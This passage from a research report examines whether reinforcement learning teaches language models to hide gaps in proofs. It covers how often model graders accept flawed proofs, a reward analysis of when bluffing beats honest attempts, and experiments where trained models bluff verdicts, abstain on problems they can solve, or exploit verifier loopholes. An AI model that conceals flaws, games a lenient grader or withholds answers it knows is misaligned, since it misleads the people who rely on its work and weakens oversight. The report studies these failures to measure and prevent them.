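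The blind judgements still show that wrong outputs from these models became more convincing. But because the reward model could not see the story, they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect on reading comprehension. This setup may be more realistic for proofs, since a grader who cannot look up a cited paper is in much the same position as that reward model.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives partial support, though it studied other kinds of text rather than proofs. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48 per cent increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common. These behaviours are similar to overclaiming rigour in a proof.

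### Blind grading of proofs

Wen and colleagues could check outputs against known answers. Most written proofs have no such reference, so experts must determine whether a proof is valid before anyone can measure how well its flaws are hidden. An evaluator could therefore have each proof read twice, once under a short time limit to see whether it convinces readers, and once by specialists with no time limit to decide whether it is valid.

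For both readings, the evaluator should mix proofs from all the checkpoints, remove the model names and format the proofs uniformly. A timed reader should see each problem only once, because a flaw is easier to spot the second time. Repeat viewings matter less for the specialists, whose job is to find the flaws. Blinding will be imperfect if one checkpoint has a recognisable style, so the evaluator can ask graders to guess which model wrote each proof and check whether they do better than chance.

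For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts to grade more than 1,300 model proofs of university-level problems. They matched experts to problems in their own fields and assigned two to each problem where possible, with a third to settle disagreements. Experts wrote a justification and marked where each error occurred. They gave full credit to valid proofs that took an unexpected route.

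The work took over 1,000 hours, or around three quarters of an hour per proof. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that four undergraduates labelled 864 competition proofs in about 90 hours, with two readers for each proof. That is around three minutes per reading, the same as the limit for Wen's reading evaluators. Repetition helped, since there were only 18 problems, but readers working at this speed may miss the flaws that a study of concealment needs to find.

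**Locating the flaw.** *FaithSieve* (2026) splits a proof into steps and defines the first erroneous step as the earliest one that makes the proof mathematically unreliable. Graders who classify only this step record one flaw per wrong proof and avoid counting later steps that fail because they depend on it. If the flaw is a missing step, graders can mark the first sentence that relies on it.

The location also shows whether a grader rejected a proof for a good reason. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs, each time objecting to errors that did not exist. Such a grader will also reject most flawed proofs, whether or not it finds the real errors. The test used a simple formal language rather than prose, but the same problem arises with any grader that is free to object to everything.

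**Classifying the wording.** After finding the invalid step, graders can classify the text around it as an admitted gap, an honest mistake or a concealed gap, like the three versions of the false claim about odd numbers. A gap counts as concealed only if the text presents the step as established and gives no specific reason that a reader could check. Graders should look for admissions throughout the answer, because an admission that an earlier lemma needs more work may appear at the end.

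Some cases will be borderline, so two people should classify the wording independently. Raw agreement can flatter them. If each marks 20 per cent of flaws as concealed at random, they will agree 0.2² + 0.8² = 68 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two graders agree on 84 per cent of flaws and would agree on 68 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

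A model that scores answers correctly may still be poor at classifying their errors in this way. On one group of problems in *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, human experts put GPT-5's accuracy at 81 per cent and a model judge put it at 82. But on one topic, the experts classed most of the errors as hallucinations, while the judge classed errors in the same answers as using a wrong algorithm.

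### Statements that have no proof

Evaluators can avoid much of the search for errors by including false statements, such as the claim about odd numbers, among the problems. Any claimed proof of a false statement must be wrong, however polished it is. The model can answer well by refuting the statement or admitting that it has found no proof.

Here too, improved mathematics can hide a change in candour. Suppose, in another invented example, that two checkpoints each attempt 50 false statements.

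| Invented example | Supervised model | Reinforcement-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Refutes the statement | 10 | 30 |
| Admits it has no proof | 16 | 2 |
| Claims a proof | 24 | 18 |

The share of attempts that claim a proof falls from 48 to 36 per cent overall, but rises from 60 per cent (24 of 40) to 90 per cent (18 of 20) among attempts that do not refute the statement. Graders still need to classify the wording, because a claimed proof may contain an honest mistake rather than a concealed gap.

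Deference to the user could also cause a rise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if people prefer answers that accept a question's premise, a reward model can learn that agreement is good, and training can then amplify agreement with false premises. It names mathematical proofs among the tasks at risk, and a request to prove something false contains such a premise. Testing the preference-trained checkpoint separately would show whether the rise came before reinforcement learning with a verifier. The set should also include true statements with similar wording, to check whether the model has merely become more or less willing to accept everything.

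### How often model graders accept wrong proofs

Experts only have time to grade a few hundred or a few thousand proofs in these designs, so most large comparisons will use a language model as the grader. Recent graders are often accurate overall but can still have a high rate of false positives.

Yang and colleagues trained models to check proofs and tested them on 238 proofs that people had labelled. The largest model, with 32 billion weights, was right 82.4 per cent of the time, and the smallest, with 8 billion, 76.8 per cent. The smallest rejected 61.7 per cent of the proofs that misused unjustified assumptions, 56.8 per cent of those with incomplete logic and 55.6 per cent of those that relied on invented results. The last two types of error are the closest to hidden gaps and made up 84.5 per cent of the wrong proofs. Weighted by how common each type was, these rates mean that the smallest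 model accepted about 43 per cent of the wrong proofs, compared with about 56 per cent for the model it started from.

Giving the grader a correct solution probably helps a great deal. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive models a correct solution and compared their verdicts with human grades for 1,000 olympiad proofs. When a pass required all three models to agree, humans had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed. The published precision and recall imply that this rule accepted about 7 per cent of all the proofs humans had failed. A majority vote accepted about 16 per cent of them, but it also passed 91 per cent of the good proofs, compared with 78 per cent when all three had to agree.

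Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues added a marking scheme in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Their grader, ProofGrader, combines several runs of OpenAI's o3. Its scores on a seven-point scale differed from the experts' scores by 0.926 points on average. Such scores are useful for ranking proofs, but an average error doesn't measure how often a grader gives a high mark to a proof with a hidden gap.

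University-level proofs have been harder to grade. Gonzalez and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable judge in their study, passed 38.0 per cent of the proofs that experts had failed.

| Source | Proofs and help given | Grader | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayzel | Olympiad, correct solution | Three models, all must agree | about 7% |
| Grayzel | Olympiad, correct solution | Three models, majority vote | about 16% |
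| Gonzalez and colleagues | University, rubric | GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Mostly competition, no solution | ProofVerifier-8B | about 43% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | University, rubric | Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% |

The rows use different proofs and different pass marks, so they can't be used to rank the graders, and a grader's accuracy on one set of proofs can't be assumed to hold for another. An overall pass rate can also look plausible while hiding mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2 per cent of the university proofs, close to the experts' 67.7 per cent, but only because two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6 per cent of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3 per cent of the good ones.

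Presentation affects some graders. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser LaTeX, though the correlations were weak (around 0.16) and GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Yang and colleagues rewrote their test proofs in different styles, and the 8-billion-parameter verifier judged 68.5 per cent of them correctly in a textbook style but only 58.2 per cent in the style of a mathematics forum.

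Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, examined how graders come to accept flawed proofs. Sometimes the grader repeats the faulty reasoning and endorses it. Sometimes it supplies the missing argument itself and passes the proof without mentioning the gap. The second error is especially damaging here because the grader repairs the flaw it should report. One of their prompts makes use of this tendency by instructing the grader to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

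Naik and colleagues found that a stricter prompt demanding step-by-step checks brought the acceptance of flawed proofs close to zero for most models, but made them reject many correct ones. There is also little material for testing graders on research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues built one test from the referee reports of *First Proof*'s second batch. It contains 16 proofs with 24 marked errors.

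### How a lenient grader can hide a rise

If a grader misses a concealed flaw, the proof counts as correct and drops out of the concealed-flaw rate altogether. Let R be the true rate, c the share of concealed flaws that the grader finds and o the share of other flaws that it finds. If it never rejects a correct proof, the measured rate is

$$R_{\text{measured}} = \frac{cR}{cR + o(1-R)}$$

Whenever c is smaller than o, the measured rate is too low. In the example at the start of this section, the true rate rose from 20 to 35 per cent. The table shows what three graders would report if the two imperfect ones found 90 per cent of the flaws that are not concealed.

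| Concealed flaws the grader finds | Supervised model | Reinforcement-trained model | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, and every other flaw | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Half, from both models | 12% | 23% | 11 points |
| Half from the supervised model, a quarter from the other | 12% | 13% | 1 point |

In the last row, training makes concealed flaws more frequent but also more polished, so the measured rise almost vanishes. The grader would also credit the reinforcement-trained model with 73 correct proofs instead of 60. Such a fall in detection is plausible, since evaluators in Wen's programming task caught about 70 per cent of the wrong programs before reinforcement learning and 52 per cent after it.

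False alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose a grader finds every real flaw but also reports a concealed gap in a tenth of the correct proofs. The supervised model has 20 correct proofs and gains two false reports, while the reinforcement-trained model has 60 and gains six. The measured rate then rises from 18 out of 82 (22 per cent) to 20 out of 46 (43 per cent). A strict grader can therefore exaggerate the rise because the reinforcement-trained model writes more correct proofs.

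To correct for both errors, experts need to reread random samples of both the proofs the grader accepted and those it rejected, separately for each checkpoint. In the last row of the table, the grader finds an average of 3.5 concealed flaws in the reinforcement-trained model's proofs. Dividing by the grader's detection rate on those proofs, a quarter, gives the true 14, while dividing by its rate of a half on the supervised model's proofs would give only 7.

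## When does reinforcement learning make bluffing pay?

A grader that misses concealed gaps makes a measurement unreliable. If the same grader also assigns rewards during training, it can teach the model to conceal more gaps. How much more depends on the reward the model could have received for honest work on the same problem.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, reduce this question to a comparison of two payoffs on a prompt where a claim of success would be false. Sometimes the model bluffs, and the unchecked claim always earns b. At other times it makes an honest attempt that a program can check. The attempt succeeds with probability p, earning r, and otherwise earns nothing, so it earns pr on average.

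Let k of the n answers in a GRPO group be bluffs and the other n − k be attempts. The group's expected mean reward is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

Both fractions are positive when the group contains both bluffs and attempts. So, on average, training makes attempts more likely if pr/b is above 1 and bluffs more likely if it is below 1. If a group contains only bluffs, the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero, so a model that has stopped attempting a problem gets no training signal to start again.

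### A case just below the threshold

Let p = 0.77, b = 1 and r = 1.2. A successful attempt earns more than a bluff, but an attempt earns 0.77 × 1.2 = 0.924 on average, so pr/b is about 0.92. In a group with two bluffs and six attempts, the expected mean reward is 0.943. Each bluff has an expected advantage of 0.057, and each attempt has an expected advantage of −0.019.

Individual groups vary a lot around these averages. In about 21 per cent of groups, all six attempts succeed and the bluffs have an advantage of −0.15. With five successes, the bluffs' reward equals the group's mean. In the remaining 42 per cent or so, four or fewer attempts succeed and the bluffs have an advantage of at least 0.15. Their average advantage is small, but it adds up over thousands of groups.

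A small improvement would remove the incentive to bluff. Attempts earn more reward than bluffs once p exceeds b/r = 0.83, or if the developer raises r to 1.3 and changes nothing else.

The calculation assumes that advantages are rewards minus the group mean, as in Olmo 3. The original GRPO also divides them by the group's standard deviation, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out both forms. In the group with six successes, the rewards are all 1 or 1.2, so their standard deviation is only 0.087 and dividing by it changes the bluffs' advantage from −0.15 to −1.73. With four successes, the advantage changes only from 0.15 to 0.30. Averaged over every possible outcome, the bluffs' advantage changes from 0.057 to about −0.19, so the same rewards would discourage bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate a similar shift for one of their own models but trained only without the division, so this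 prediction is untested. Anyone who applies the threshold to a published model needs to know which version its developers used.

### Three tasks with a built-in bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov built tasks in which one verdict earns a reward without a check.

| | Logic | Code | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems where a bluff is possible | Goals that don't follow from the rules | Buggy programs | School mathematics problems |
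| Unchecked answer, earns b | "Derivable", without a valid proof | "Correct" | "I don't know" |
| Honest attempt, earns r if valid | "Underivable", with a list of everything that does follow | "Buggy", with an input on which the program fails | A numerical answer |
| Problems where the unchecked verdict is right | Goals that do follow | Correct programs | None |

The logic task uses Datalog, a simple rule language. Each problem gives facts, rules and a goal. Replacing one item in one rule turns a derivable goal into an underivable one. A valid proof of a derivable goal earns 1, and claiming "derivable" without a valid proof earns 0.6.

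In the code task, half the Python functions are correct and half contain a single planted bug. One function computes the nth term of an arithmetic progression, and its buggy copy uses n − 2 where the original has n − 1. With first term 1, difference 2 and n = 5, the original returns 9 and the copy returns 7, so this input is a valid counterexample. Before reinforcement learning, the model's most likely answer was that the buggy copy was correct, but three of its eight sampled answers gave a valid counterexample.

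The abstention task reverses the roles. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. Adding λ to all three payoffs doesn't change the advantages. Abstaining then earns λ for certain, while an attempt earns 1 + λ with probability p and 0 otherwise. Training can therefore teach the model to say "I don't know" when it does know the answer.

For the logic and code tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov first fine-tuned small models on example answers, so the runs start from what this report calls supervised models. They measure honesty on the problems in the table's first row, as the share for which the model's most likely answer is the honest verdict. They say a run survives if it ends at 60 per cent or more and collapses if it ends at 20 per cent or less.

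They also needed to separate the size of the reward from the effect of checking. In a control they call the lottery, an honest verdict earns r at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not its evidence is valid. The expected reward at the start is the same as under the checker, but improving the evidence doesn't increase it.

### Races below the threshold

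The table shows the nearest tested ratio at which every run with the checker collapsed, and the nearest at which every such run survived. The ratios are calculated from the success rate before reinforcement learning. "Sharpened" models had already been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid evidence.

| Task and starting model | p | Collapse | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
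| Logic, two-level, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three-level, sharpened | 0.77 | none seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention, Qwen | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, as the comparison of pr with b predicts. Many of these entries are based on a single run, and the gaps for code are wide.

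Comparing pr/b with 1 fails to predict the outcome slightly below 1, where honesty survived in some runs. On the two-level logic task at a starting ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker lost much of their honesty and then recovered, ending between 68 and 85 per cent. All four lottery runs ended at 1 per cent or less. The difference arose because the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86 under the checker, which lifted pr/b to about 1.06. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the model's attempts must succeed often enough to earn more reward than bluffing before training replaces them with bluffs.

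A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only the problems it finds easy. To test for this, they checked how often the starting model succeeded on the problems the trained models still attempted. By the end of training, the trained models' attempts succeeded 12 points more often than the starting model's. Choosing easier problems accounted for about one point of the gain, and better attempts for about 11.

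The worked case above, with r/b = 1.2, has almost the same payoff ratio as the logic runs at 0.93. One of the two runs with the checker ended 76 per cent honest. The other fell to 7 per cent and had recovered only to 35 per cent when training stopped. The lottery run ended at zero. The two runs with the checker were about equally honest through step 30, which suggests that chance can decide the outcome this close to the threshold.

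Before training the three-level model at 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov also recorded a prediction that each run with the checker would have a 4 to 13 per cent chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker survived, although they ended at 20 to 47 per cent, while the lottery runs ended at almost zero. The prediction is better evidence for the race than a fit to finished runs would be, but it was tested on only three runs with the checker.

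One run also did not collapse into abstention at a ratio below 1. At a penalty 1.25 times the predicted threshold, the model still answered 94 per cent of the held-out problems, because its accuracy had risen enough to make answering worthwhile. At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99 per cent of them, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives a related collapse when wrong answers are penalised.

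### When the unchecked answer is sometimes right

Just above the threshold, honesty on code first fell almost to zero, although the comparison of two payoffs implies that it should rise from the start. That comparison leaves out the correct programs, which the model should call "correct". Training quickly teaches the model to do so, and because buggy programs look like correct ones, it starts calling them "correct" too.

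Bottman and Oblomkov add this pull to the threshold as a correction, κ. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest when

$$\tilde{p}\,r > (1 + \kappa)\,b, \qquad \text{where } \kappa = \frac{c}{b}\cdot\frac{W_o}{W_t}\cdot s$$

If h is the probability that the model gives the honest verdict on a problem where a bluff is possible, h(1 − h) measures how undecided the model is. It is 0.25 when both verdicts are equally likely and 0 when the model always gives the same one. W_t is the sum of these values over the buggy programs. W_o is the corresponding sum over the correct programs, where h is the probability of the mistaken verdict "buggy". The success rate p̃ gives more weight to buggy programs on which the model is undecided, and c is the penalty for a mistaken "buggy" verdict on a correct program. The coupling s measures how strongly an update on a correct program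 moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program.

For the Qwen coder, W_o/W_t was 1.04, s was 0.89 and c equalled b, so κ was about 0.92. Honesty would therefore rise from the first step only if p̃r/b exceeded about 1.9, or about 2.1 with the ordinary success rate p in place of p̃. Once the model always calls correct programs correct, W_o is close to zero, so κ vanishes and the threshold returns to 1.

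In runs with a ratio between the two values, honesty should fall and then recover. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder's honesty fell from 66 per cent to zero by step 30 and recovered to 39 per cent by step 100. Phi's fell from 65 to 7 per cent and recovered to 49 per cent by step 200. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coder at the same ratio on buggy programs alone, which removes the pull, its honesty at step 10 was 92 per cent instead of 26 per cent. They ran this test only once, and the model ended up calling every correct program buggy.

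The same coupling works in the other direction, so if the reward for a valid counterexample is too high, the models start calling correct programs buggy too. The measured couplings imply that this happens above a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, both models called about as many correct programs correct as before training. At a ratio of 3, they correctly identified most buggy programs, but the share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80 to 45 per cent for the coder and from 74 to 52 per cent for Phi. Testing only buggy programs would have shown a large gain in honesty and missed this decline.

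### A probe that still separates the cases

A collapsed model might have lost the ability to recognise an underivable goal, in which case its false verdicts would be mistakes rather than bluffs. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the internal activity of the starting two-level logic model, where it separated derivable from underivable goals with 99 per cent accuracy. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten collapsed models.

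In random pairs of one derivable and one underivable goal, the probe scored the derivable goal higher 92 to 99 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. But the underivable goals' scores had risen, so with its original cutoff the probe classed 55 to 98 per cent of them as derivable, as the models now did too.

This is good evidence against a simple loss of knowledge, which would have mixed the two groups together. It is weaker evidence of anything like deceit. The couplings on this task were close to 1, so an update moved the verdict on nearly every problem by a similar amount. A general lean towards "derivable" could therefore produce much the same result, even if the model did not use the information the probe finds. Anthropic had similar difficulty labelling examples of deception. About a quarter of the labels changed on re-checking, because deception is hard to distinguish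 from confusion.

Fitting a comparable probe for proofs would be difficult because it would require many pairs of similar proofs, one sound and one with a gap, and labels from experts who had found every gap. Even then, the probe might respond to how the gap is worded instead of the fact that the reasoning is invalid there.

### Why the timing of a checkpoint matters

The percentages below are honest verdicts in individual runs, all with the checker except the lottery run.

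| Run (pr/b) | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 | Step 100 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (0.80) | 99 | 85 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Logic (0.95) | 99 | 89 | 61 | 42 | 6 | 38 | 68 |
| Logic, lottery (0.95) | 99 | 86 | 41 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Logic (1.07) | 99 | 89 | 84 | 90 | 96 | 94 | – |
| Code, Qwen coder (1.25) | 66 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 39 | – |

A researcher who compared the starting model only with step 80 of the logic run at 0.95 would conclude that training had almost eliminated honesty. With only step 160, the researcher would see honesty fall from 99 to 68 per cent and would miss that the model had bluffed on almost every underivable goal at step 80. At step 80, the run is also hard to distinguish from the lottery run, which never recovered. An early checkpoint can therefore exaggerate the lasting effect of training, and a late one can miss a phase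 of bluffing.

The model's attempts may recover if the remaining ones are succeeding more often and pr/b is approaching 1. If the model has stopped making attempts, further training at the same payoffs is unlikely to bring them back. A series of checkpoints is therefore more informative if it records both how often the model attempts a problem and how often those attempts succeed.

Other training runs have also changed abruptly or temporarily. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, the model's abstention rate on easy puzzles jumped to 97 per cent around step 80, then fell to 10 per cent by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually abstained on everything. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary rise as the model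 learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest it was a race, which a lottery control could test.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the training pass rate of its model, which writes formal proofs in Lean, surged around step 80 because the model had found loopholes in the checking system. Training resumed from that step with a repaired reward. A checkpoint from before the surge could have seemed free of fake proofs, even though further training on the original reward would soon produce many.

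Earlier rewards also affect honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two versions of the three-level logic model on the same final payoffs. The version that began with those payoffs fell to between 4 and 15 per cent honest and ended at 20 to 47 per cent. The version first trained only for valid evidence never fell below 67 per cent in three runs. Both versions were over 90 per cent honest when the last stage began, so a comparison starting there would not reveal the reason for this difference.

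### A proof grader that misses the gap

These experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights and at most 200 training steps, and each code setting had only one run. Bottman and Oblomkov also designed the rewards to favor bluffing, although adding hidden tests could have caught the buggy programs. A verdict takes one word, while a written proof has many steps and many ways to skip over a gap. The numerical thresholds therefore don't apply to proofs, but the comparison of rewards can.

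Suppose a model can either hide a missing step behind a stock phrase or try to prove it. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt earns nothing. If the grader gives full marks to a fraction β of proofs with hidden gaps and a fraction a of valid proofs, hiding the step earns more reward on average when β > ap.

A grader that never detects the gap has β = 1. Since neither a nor p can exceed 1, an honest attempt can never have the higher expected reward, and better mathematics can only reduce its disadvantage. Bottman and Oblomkov could set r above b, but a proof has a maximum mark, and this grader gives it to sound and gapped proofs alike. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) contains a small example of this kind of failure. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits, but the verifier checked only the last pair, so an answer with only that pair right earned as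 much as a fully correct one.

With a more accurate grader, honest attempts can succeed often enough to earn more reward than bluffing. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38 per cent of the flawed university proofs in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues. If it passed hidden gaps at that rate and accepted every valid proof, concealing a gap would earn more reward on average than an honest attempt on problems where honest attempts succeed less than 38 per cent of the time. Grayzel's majority vote passed about 16 per cent of bad olympiad proofs and 91 per cent of good ones, which would lower that threshold to about 18 per cent. The 38 and 16 per cent rates are averages over all kinds of flaw. Hidden gaps may pass more often, in which case concealment would earn more reward on a wider range of problems.

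*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) also analyses GRPO with an unreliable verifier, but arrives at a more optimistic rule. In its model, wrong answers die out as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and verifier errors only slow the learning. Rad and colleagues confirmed this threshold by adding artificial errors to the rewards for a coding task. Both graders above meet the rule's condition. But the rule assumes that the model sometimes answers correctly, so that training can make correct answers more likely. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that if the model never solves a problem, its answers to that problem stay 100 per cent wrong. Training can then change only which wrong answers it gives, and those may include more bluffs and fewer admissions of failure.

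The marks for an admitted gap therefore matter. In an invented example, a proof is sound except for one step that the model cannot prove. If the model admits the gap, a grader would give the proof three marks out of seven, or 0.43 of the total. If the model hides the gap, the proof gets full marks 38 per cent of the time.

| Mark when the grader catches the hidden gap | Average for hiding it | Mark for admitting it |
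|---|---|---|
| Three out of seven | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Zero | 0.38 | 0.43 |

If a detected bluff earns the same partial credit as admitting the gap, the model loses no reward by bluffing. Admission earns more reward here only because the grader penalises concealment. Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar effect on short-answer competition mathematics. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent and raised abstention from almost zero to 34 per cent, so the model also gave fewer correct answers.

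The correction term also has a counterpart in proofs. On easier problems, a proof that skips a routine step "by a standard argument" can deserve full marks. Training on those problems could make the phrase more common on hard ones too, even where it doesn't increase the reward. If so, we would expect stock phrases to become more common early in training and then fade. Rewarding admissions too much could instead lead the model to report gaps in steps it could justify.

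Also, b stayed fixed in these experiments, whereas a model that writes proofs can get better at hiding gaps. Rad and colleagues note that a verifier's error rates may drift during training, as the evaluators' error rates did in Wen's programming task. The honest attempts would then have to improve faster than the bluffs become convincing.

A poor grader doesn't always lead to visible bluffing. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. A language model marked each proof out of seven, using a rubric with partial credit, deductions and a list of claims that earn no points. They also removed problems that the starting model never solved in their samples, where a bluff would be least likely to be compared with a valid proof.

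On one set of proof problems, the score rose from 33 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 45 per cent after reinforcement learning. An experienced evaluator read a sample of the final model's proofs and found no clear sign that it was exploiting the grader used for testing, although that grader was occasionally a little generous. The evaluator and the grader disagreed strongly on only one answer, which came from a version that revised its proofs over several rounds. The evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps in it, but Qu and colleagues do not consider this deliberate, because other models often tried the same approach. The evaluator described the style of the original Qwen model but not the supervised checkpoint's, so we can't tell from these comments whether reinforcement learning changed how often the model conceals a flaw.

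## Do flawed derivations become more common after reinforcement learning?

Comparing payoffs shows when hiding a gap would earn a model more reward, but finding out whether trained models hide gaps more often requires checking their work. Most of the evidence comes from short-answer mathematics, where models are rewarded for correct final answers and a language model later judges their reasoning. Researchers usually report the flawed-positive share, which is the proportion of solutions with a correct final answer that reach it through invalid reasoning. Their results conflict, with the share falling in one long training run and staying near 30 per cent in another.

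### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

An answer check gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation, so it isn't obvious that training on answers should improve the reasoning at all. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it usually does. (They are not the group that tested human evaluators.) Let p be the share of a model's solutions with sound reasoning, α the probability that sound reasoning leads to the correct answer, and β the probability that unsound reasoning does. In a large GRPO group with rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward μ is pα + (1 − p)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected advantages are

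$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Sound reasoning therefore becomes more likely whenever α is larger than β. If p = 0.4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the model answers 54 per cent of the questions correctly, and a third of those correct answers are flawed positives. Sound solutions have an average advantage of 0.72 and unsound ones −0.48. If training raised p to 0.7 and left α and β unchanged, the flawed-positive share would fall from a third to an eighth.

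But the average of −0.48 combines two outcomes. An unsound solution with a wrong answer has an advantage of −1.08, while one with the right answer has an advantage of 0.92, the same as a sound solution. Training therefore reinforces every flawed positive, and unsound reasoning declines only because it leads to wrong answers more often than right ones.

A shortcut that succeeds more often than the model's average solution would not decline. Suppose that testing a few cases and extrapolating gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The shortcut's expected advantage is (0.80 − 0.54)/0.5, or about 0.52, so training would make it more common until the model's overall success rate on the problem passed 80 per cent. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of exception, where training could reinforce biases in a base model that happen to lead to correct answers.

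For written proofs, α and β would be the rates at which a grader passes sound and unsound proofs, respectively. If the grader catches most miscalculations but passes most hidden gaps, training could make unsound proofs rarer overall but hidden gaps more common.

### One run improved and another did not

Wen and colleagues also tracked the quality of reasoning during a training run. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a published variant of GRPO, on about 17,000 problems with an answer check. The run took more than two weeks on 32 GPUs and reached an accuracy of around 44 per cent, short of the 50 per cent that DAPO's developers reported. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked several times whether each solution's reasoning was accurate and complete, and the researchers confirmed some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

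In this run, among solutions with correct answers, the share with flawed reasoning fell from the first training steps and kept falling. This happened both on easy problems, which the base model had solved at least once in 64 attempts, and on hard ones, which it had never solved.

After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy problems correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of the solutions. On the hard problems, accuracy rose faster than the share of sound reasoning, so the number of flawed positives could rise even as their share fell. For example, if accuracy rose from 10 to 40 per cent and the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from 50 to 60 per cent, flawed positives would increase from 5 to 16 per 100 attempts.

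A second comparison gave the base model and a finished DAPO-trained model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The usual measure counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt gives the right answer. The stricter measure also requires sound reasoning in that attempt. For example, suppose four of ten attempts give the right answer and one of those four is sound. Five attempts picked at random then have a 98 per cent chance of including a right answer but only a 50 per cent chance of including the sound one.

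On two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model caught up with the trained one when only answers counted. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead no matter how many attempts both had. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on a third that includes many physics questions.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found a less encouraging trend. They first collected correct answers from three models before any further training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, while Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B had already been through later stages of training. Qwen3-32B, used as the judge, flagged invalid reasoning in 20 to 40 per cent of these correct answers.

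To approximate stages of learning, they then sorted problems by how often a model solved them. Flawed positives were common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved. This result compares hard and easy problems for a model whose weights didn't change, so it doesn't show that flawed positives decline during training. When Ding and colleagues actually trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer check, accuracy rose steadily and the flawed-positive share stayed at around 30 per cent.

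If the share of correct answers with flawed derivations stays constant while accuracy rises, the number of flawed positives rises too. For example, if accuracy doubled from 30 to 60 per cent and the share stayed at 30 per cent, there would be 18 flawed positives per 100 attempts instead of 9. Unsound solutions would also reach the right answer more often, in 18 of 58 cases after training compared with 9 of 79 before.

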